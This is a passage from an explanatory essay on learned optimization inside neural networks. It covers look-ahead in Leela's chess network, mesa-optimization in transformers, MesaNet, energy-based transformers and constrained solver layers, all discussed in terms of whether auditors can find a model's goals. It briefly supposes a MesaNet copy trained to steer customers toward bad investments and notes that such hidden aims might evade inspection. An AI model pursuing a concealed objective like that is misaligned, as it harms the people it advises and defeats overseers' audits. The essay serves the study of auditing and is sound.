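Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network with the tree search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine its activity one square at a time. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network could not.

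In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. A network could have learned to favor such knight moves without computing the rook's later move. But if it looks ahead, its activations for the h4 square should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards and copied its activity on one square, in one layer, from the run on the changed board into the run on the original. Copying the tenth layer's activity on the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the square where the first move lands and the altered square,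 the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that carries this information back to the first move. Attention layers contain several heads, each with its own table of how much every square draws on every other. In one head of the twelfth layer, the square of the first move often draws strongly on the square of the third. Setting that entry in the table to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together.

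Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece making that move. The network could still use information about the move itself. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

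A simple probe on Leela's network predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy when given the square where the first would land. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights. The 92% applies to difficult puzzles that Leela solves, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

### Several lines of play, but no known goal

Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle, but a search also compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) therefore examined 609 positions in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square where one option's first move landed made the other option more likely. Disturbing the square of that option's third move often had the same effect, so the later consequences of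 both options seem to affect the choice.

Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although probes for the seventh did only somewhat better on Leela than on a random network. The head that carries information back from the third move could do the same from the fifth. It responded to certain patterns of captures and follow-up moves, wherever they occurred in the sequence. This head mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another mattered more in the remaining lines. Cruz couldn't establish whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

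This is good evidence that a system with a built-in search can still develop look-ahead in its learned parts. It doesn't show whether the built-in search makes learned look-ahead weaker or stronger, because nobody in these studies trained the same network without the search. The Sokoban networks learned to plan without a built-in search, so planning can arise either way.

The experiments also don't show that Leela's network has a goal of its own. Representing future moves would help a network predict a search's choices whether or not it contained anything like a goal. Neither study located a score that the network uses to compare lines of play, so it doesn't clearly meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Neither study found it choosing moves for any purpose other than playing good chess.

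### When other habits override the look-ahead

The look-ahead doesn't always determine the network's move either. Sandmann and colleagues checked which move the network would prefer after each layer if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did after the final layer. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, which met much the same conditions as 23,601 solved ones.

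The look-ahead was still working in these cases. Copying activity from altered boards produced the same pattern as in solved puzzles, though with smaller effects. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced a forcing move, such as a check or a capture, with a quiet one.

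Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They estimated which change in its activity would make it choose moves that reduce the opponent's threats, then applied the opposite change near the end of the network. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved, so the preference for safe play sometimes helps.

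Other results make it less plausible that this caution is a hidden goal. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so its two outputs conflicted. The training objective didn't favor the cautious move either. When the researchers ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. They think caution is a good general habit that the network carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

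The researchers then restored the tree search and counted how often the full engine played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles. They compared the ordinary prior with one read from the network one layer earlier, before most of the cautious shift.

| Search budget (positions) | Ordinary prior | Prior from one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
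| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a budget of one position, the engine plays the prior's top move, so the first zero follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles. In the rest of the table, as in the two-move example, the search corrects a misleading prior but needs more simulations when the prior is worse.

Someone who knew only that the engine tries to win would predict the wrong first move in 46% of these puzzles at a budget of 8, and in fewer than 1% at 2,048. The error rate would be much lower in ordinary positions, since these puzzles are ones where the network fails. The improvement from more search also depends on Leela using the exact rules of chess, unlike the robot planners whose plans got worse with more search. An operator who reduced the budget to save money would give the learned prior more influence over the engine's moves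 without changing the search code or the rules that define winning.

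## What built-in optimizers cost, and whether language models can use them

Search takes computing time, which affects whether anyone builds an optimizer into a network. Dalrymple's condition was that the optimizer must not make the network worse at its task. This condition is hardest to meet in language modelling, because ordinary transformers dominate it. One line of research began with signs that transformers may already be solving a small optimization problem as they process text.

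### Least squares inside a transformer

A language model can pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tested whether the network does this by running an optimization algorithm. They trained transformers to predict artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, a hidden matrix $W$ produces each vector $s_{t+1}$ from the previous vector $s_t$. A good predictor has to estimate $W$ from the vectors so far, and the standard method is to find the matrix $\Phi$ that minimises

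$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

They proved that one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of standard attention, can take exactly one gradient descent step on this objective. When they trained such a layer, it learned almost exactly the weights in their proof, and its error matched that of a single gradient step.

The evidence is less direct for full transformers. The first layer learned to copy each vector next to the one after it, which creates the pairs that least squares needs. Probes could read the upcoming vector more accurately from later layers and with more context. As context grew, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks also fell almost exactly like those of an algorithm the team had derived in theory, run for three and seven steps respectively. The team had tuned that algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate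 the networks, so the match is impressive. But two different methods can make similar errors, and ordinary text is much more complicated than these sequences.

If the interpretation is right, these networks are mesa-optimizers whose objective can be written in one line. Nobody managed to write such an objective for the Sokoban network.

### When training finds the algorithm

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves under what conditions training produces this algorithm in a single layer of linear attention. In the paper's sequences, $W$ acts on each coordinate separately and preserves its magnitude. If the coordinates of the first vector are independent with mean zero, and training starts from suitable weights, the layer learns to take one gradient step on the least-squares objective.

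One step may be a poor solution, however. In long sequences, the layer's prediction for each coordinate is the correct value multiplied by $a x_1^2$, where $x_1$ is the coordinate's starting value and $a$ is a step size fixed by training. The training loss is lowest at

$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_1^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x_1^6]}$$

For starting values from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, this is $3\sigma^4 / (15\sigma^6)$, or $1/(5\sigma^2)$. Since $x_1^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, the prediction averages a fifth of the correct value, and more context doesn't help. The layer does work if each sequence starts with a single nonzero coordinate that always has the same size, because one step size then suits every sequence.

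The data can also change what the layer learns. Zheng and colleagues proved that if every sequence starts from a vector of ones, training generally doesn't produce an ordinary gradient step on this objective. They point out that deeper networks can take more steps, so the weak predictions come from using only one layer. But an auditor couldn't assume one trained transformer minimises the least-squares objective just because another does.

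### The mesa-layer

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues also wrote the computation into the architecture. Each token in an attention layer has a value $v$ as well as a key $k$ and a query $q$. Their mesa-layer finds the matrix that best predicts the values from the keys so far:

$$\hat{\Phi}_t = \arg\min_{\Phi} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{t'=1}^{t} \lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda} \lVert \Phi \rVert^2$$

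The last term keeps the matrix small, and $\lambda$ is learned during training. The layer then applies the matrix to the current query and outputs $\hat{\Phi}_t q_t$.

Suppose all these vectors are single numbers. The keys so far are 1 and 2, their values are 1 and 6, and $1/\lambda$ is 0.2. The solution is

$$\hat{\Phi} = \frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 6}{1^2 + 2^2 + 0.2} = \frac{13}{5.2} = 2.5$$

so a query of 2 gives an output of 5. Gradient descent from zero with a step size of 0.1 would reach 1.3, 1.92 and 2.22 after one, two and three steps. The mesa-layer gets the exact answer at once, and in the experiments it did better than six layers of linear attention. A two-layer network with ordinary attention followed by a mesa-layer had the lowest errors of all the models that von Oswald and colleagues tried, including seven-layer transformers.

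### MesaNet

The original mesa-layer had to process tokens one at a time. In a model with about 400 million parameters, this made it roughly ten times slower than newer designs. It also couldn't be trained to forget old information, which made its predictions much worse. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, fixed both problems. Their layer keeps two running totals:

$$G_t = \beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top + \gamma_t\, G_{t-1}, \qquad H_t = \beta_t\, k_t k_t^\top + \gamma_t\, H_{t-1}$$

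The network computes $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$, which lie between 0 and 1. A small $\gamma_t$ makes old pairs fade quickly, and a small $\beta_t$ gives the new pair little weight. The output is

$$G_t (H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t$$

where $\Lambda$ does the job of $1/\lambda$. In the example, with no fading and full weight for each pair, $G$ is 13 and $H$ is 5, which again gives $13/5.2$ times the query.

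The layer avoids inverting the matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution to a set of linear equations step by step. Each step relies mostly on the same operation as linear attention, so graphics processors can handle many tokens in parallel during training. With zero steps, the layer is a form of linear attention.

The team trained language models with 140 million to 1 billion parameters, changing only the layer that combines information across tokens. They compared MesaNet with a transformer and with other recurrent networks, which compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory. One measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. Over six collections of text, the largest MesaNet averaged 13.79. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that takes one gradient step per token instead of solving the whole problem,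 averaged 13.87, and Mamba2, another recurrent network, averaged 14.58. MesaNet roughly matched the transformer.

The table gives accuracy on three groups of tests for models with 1 billion parameters.

| Model | Reasoning over longer passages | Recalling facts from the prompt | Unscrambling words after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 45.5% | 52.3% | 7.0% |
| Transformer that sees only the last 1,024 tokens | 45.7% | 40.8% | 6.7% |
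| MesaNet | 45.0% | 41.8% | 10.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8% | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| Mamba2 | 41.6% | 37.7% | 4.2% |

MesaNet's weakness is recall, because it has to recover earlier information from its running totals, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token. MesaNet also predicted early tokens in each text better than the transformer and late ones worse, a difference that its average perplexity doesn't show.

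The comparison with Gated DeltaNet best shows what exact optimization adds. Perplexity fell by about 0.6% and recall rose by a little over two percentage points, which is a real improvement but a small one for the extra work.

A mesa-layer with $k$ solver steps needs roughly $k$ times as much arithmetic as linear attention, and the main experiments used 30 steps. When each solver could stop once its answer was accurate enough, the solvers averaged about nine steps and the predictions were no worse. Limiting every solver to the same reduced number of steps did make predictions worse, especially late in a text. MesaNet generated text about as fast as other recurrent networks, because moving data in memory takes more time than the arithmetic. Von Oswald and colleagues still call the extra computation MesaNet's biggest shortcoming.

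So MesaNet meets Dalrymple's condition when compared with other recurrent networks. It meets the condition against transformers only on some tasks, and only at sizes far smaller than the leading models.

### What an auditor learns from a mesa-layer

MesaNet is close to what Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019, because people write the search procedure and training supplies the objective. An auditor can locate the objective in every mesa-layer and calculate exactly how it affects that layer's output. In the example, removing the second pair would change $\hat{\Phi}$ from 2.5 to 0.83 and lower the output for a query of 2 from 5 to 1.67. Tracing the influence of one remembered item is usually much harder in an ordinary network.

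But a mesa-layer's objective is to predict learned values from learned keys. We can know this objective without knowing what the keys and values represent, and both come from weights learned in training. Each mesa-layer also solves several such problems in parallel, and ordinary network layers process the results before the next mesa-layer receives them.

Even a completely explicit objective for one part of a network can reveal very little about what the whole network is pursuing. Suppose engineers trained one copy of MesaNet to give honest financial advice and another to steer customers towards bad investments. Every mesa-layer in both copies would minimise the same formula. The copies would differ in their learned weights, which an auditor would have to examine with the same interpretability tools used on a transformer. If either model made plans, the planning could be spread over many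 layers, none of which would have the plan's goal as its objective.

### Energy-based transformers

A different approach gives the whole model one objective. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained transformers to output an energy, a single number that is low when a possible continuation fits the preceding text. To predict the next token, the model starts with random numbers and improves them by gradient descent:

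$$\hat{y}_{i+1} = \hat{y}_i - \alpha \nabla_{\hat{y}} E_\theta(x, \hat{y}_i)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $\hat{y}$ is the current guess at the probabilities of the next token, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The model can also repeat this from several random initial guesses and keep the result with the lowest energy. Training compares the final guess with the real next token and backpropagates through all the steps, which requires second derivatives of the energy.

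The results for text are mixed. The table compares the perplexity of two models trained in the same way.

| Text | Ordinary transformer | Energy-based transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Elementary maths questions | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| Matching brackets | 131.5 | 125.3 |

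The energy-based model did worse on familiar text but better on three of the four unfamiliar kinds. Energy-based transformers also improved up to 35% faster than ordinary ones as the researchers increased the data, model size and other quantities. Gladstone and colleagues therefore expect them to overtake ordinary transformers at the scale of the leading models. That extends the trend a long way, because their largest model had 800 million parameters and they estimate that leading models use about 1,000 times more data.

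Running the optimizer for longer can improve a prediction, but only if training has given the energy a suitable shape. On the bracket task, extra steps reduced perplexity by 7.2%, or by 18.7% when combined with choosing among several guesses. For a model trained with a fixed step size instead of a random one, extra steps alone raised perplexity by 1.5%. The robot planners that lost good plans as they searched had a similar problem.

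An auditor can use an energy-based transformer to score any continuation. For text, this adds little, since ordinary language models already assign probabilities to tokens. It is more useful for video, where ordinary networks don't usually provide such a score. In either case, a low energy means that a continuation is likely, not that it is true or harmless. A convincing lie could fit the preceding text very well. The scoring function is also an entire transformer, so knowing where the objective is doesn't make it readable.

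The method also takes a lot of computation. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) reports figures for a small energy-based language model with six transformer blocks. Two rounds of improvement and a final evaluation take as much computation as seven forward passes, and the sequence is twice as long as usual. With eight candidate answers, that becomes 56 passes, while an ordinary transformer needs one.

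Later work has mostly extended the idea in other directions. *OpenEBFM* (2026) describes energy-based foundation models in its subtitle as a scalable architecture. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) reports high-quality images of 256 by 256 pixels, whereas many earlier energy-based models managed only 32 by 32. It uses contrastive training, which lowers the energy of real examples and raises that of others. Gladstone and colleagues had avoided this method because they expected it to scale badly, but their own models struggled when one prompt had many good answers, as in image generation. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* does use energy-based layers in language models, but the models have only around a hundred million parameters, and the paper leaves their speed to future work.

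### What more general solvers cost

A mesa-layer needs relatively little compute because its optimization problem has no inequality constraints, so it can be solved with one set of linear equations. Layers that can guarantee a safety limit or a fairness rule need a more general solver, which usually takes much more compute.

Zhao and colleagues compared several solvers for such layers on planning problems, Sudoku and problems with curved constraints. CVXPY layers ran out of memory at 1,000 variables, while the team's method used almost the same amount of memory at every size they tested. On Sudoku, the backward pass of CVXPY layers was also extremely slow and unstable. Another method, which avoids the large KKT matrix, converged in training only when its error tolerance was tightened from the default $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-12}$, which made it far slower. On these tasks, training with the team's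 method reduced the loss about as well as training with exact gradients.

The method assumes that the active constraints are known, and this assumption is hard to avoid. Suppose a layer chooses the $y$ closest to 100, subject to $y \le 100x$. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is 100 just below $x = 1$, where the constraint determines the answer, and 0 just above it, where the constraint no longer matters. A solver with a small error could return the same answer in both cases, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no continuous formula based on such answers can always give nearly the right gradient.

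Even the fastest general solvers would be slow inside a language model. The quickest one described earlier took 26 milliseconds to solve a quadratic program of size 5,000. If each of a model's 32 layers solved one such problem per token, the solvers alone would take about 0.8 seconds per token, or nearly seven minutes for a 500-token answer. A designer could use smaller problems or put a single solver layer at the end, as in the fairness experiments. That layer could enforce a rule on the network's output, but it wouldn't reveal why the network produced that output.

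### Who uses these designs in late 2026

Developers publish few details about the architectures of the leading language models, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them contains something like a mesa-layer. In 2025, Gladstone and colleagues knew of no foundation model (a large model trained for general use) that was energy-based. A standard transformer computes the probabilities of the next token in a fixed number of steps and has no handwritten objective to inspect when it runs.

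Explicit objectives are more common in planners that use world models, such as RoboJEPA, but a world model doesn't have to come with a planner. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the company's latest system as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer" that generates images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs says its world models can help robots plan, but a robot would still need an objective to choose among the predicted futures. Atlas could therefore become part of a planner with either an explicit objective or entirely learned goals.

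AMI Labs is the company most closely associated with LeCun's objective-driven design, and it isn't trying to build a better chatbot. In Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, Dina reported. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers released in late May from his circle as evidence that current world models are still brittle.

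The company has said much less about what it will sell. Michael Rabbat, its vice-president of world models, said in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing product plans publicly, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. Even Physicl, which supplies data to world-model developers, knew little about what they would use it for. Until AMI describes a product, outsiders can't check which cost functions and guardrails it contains.
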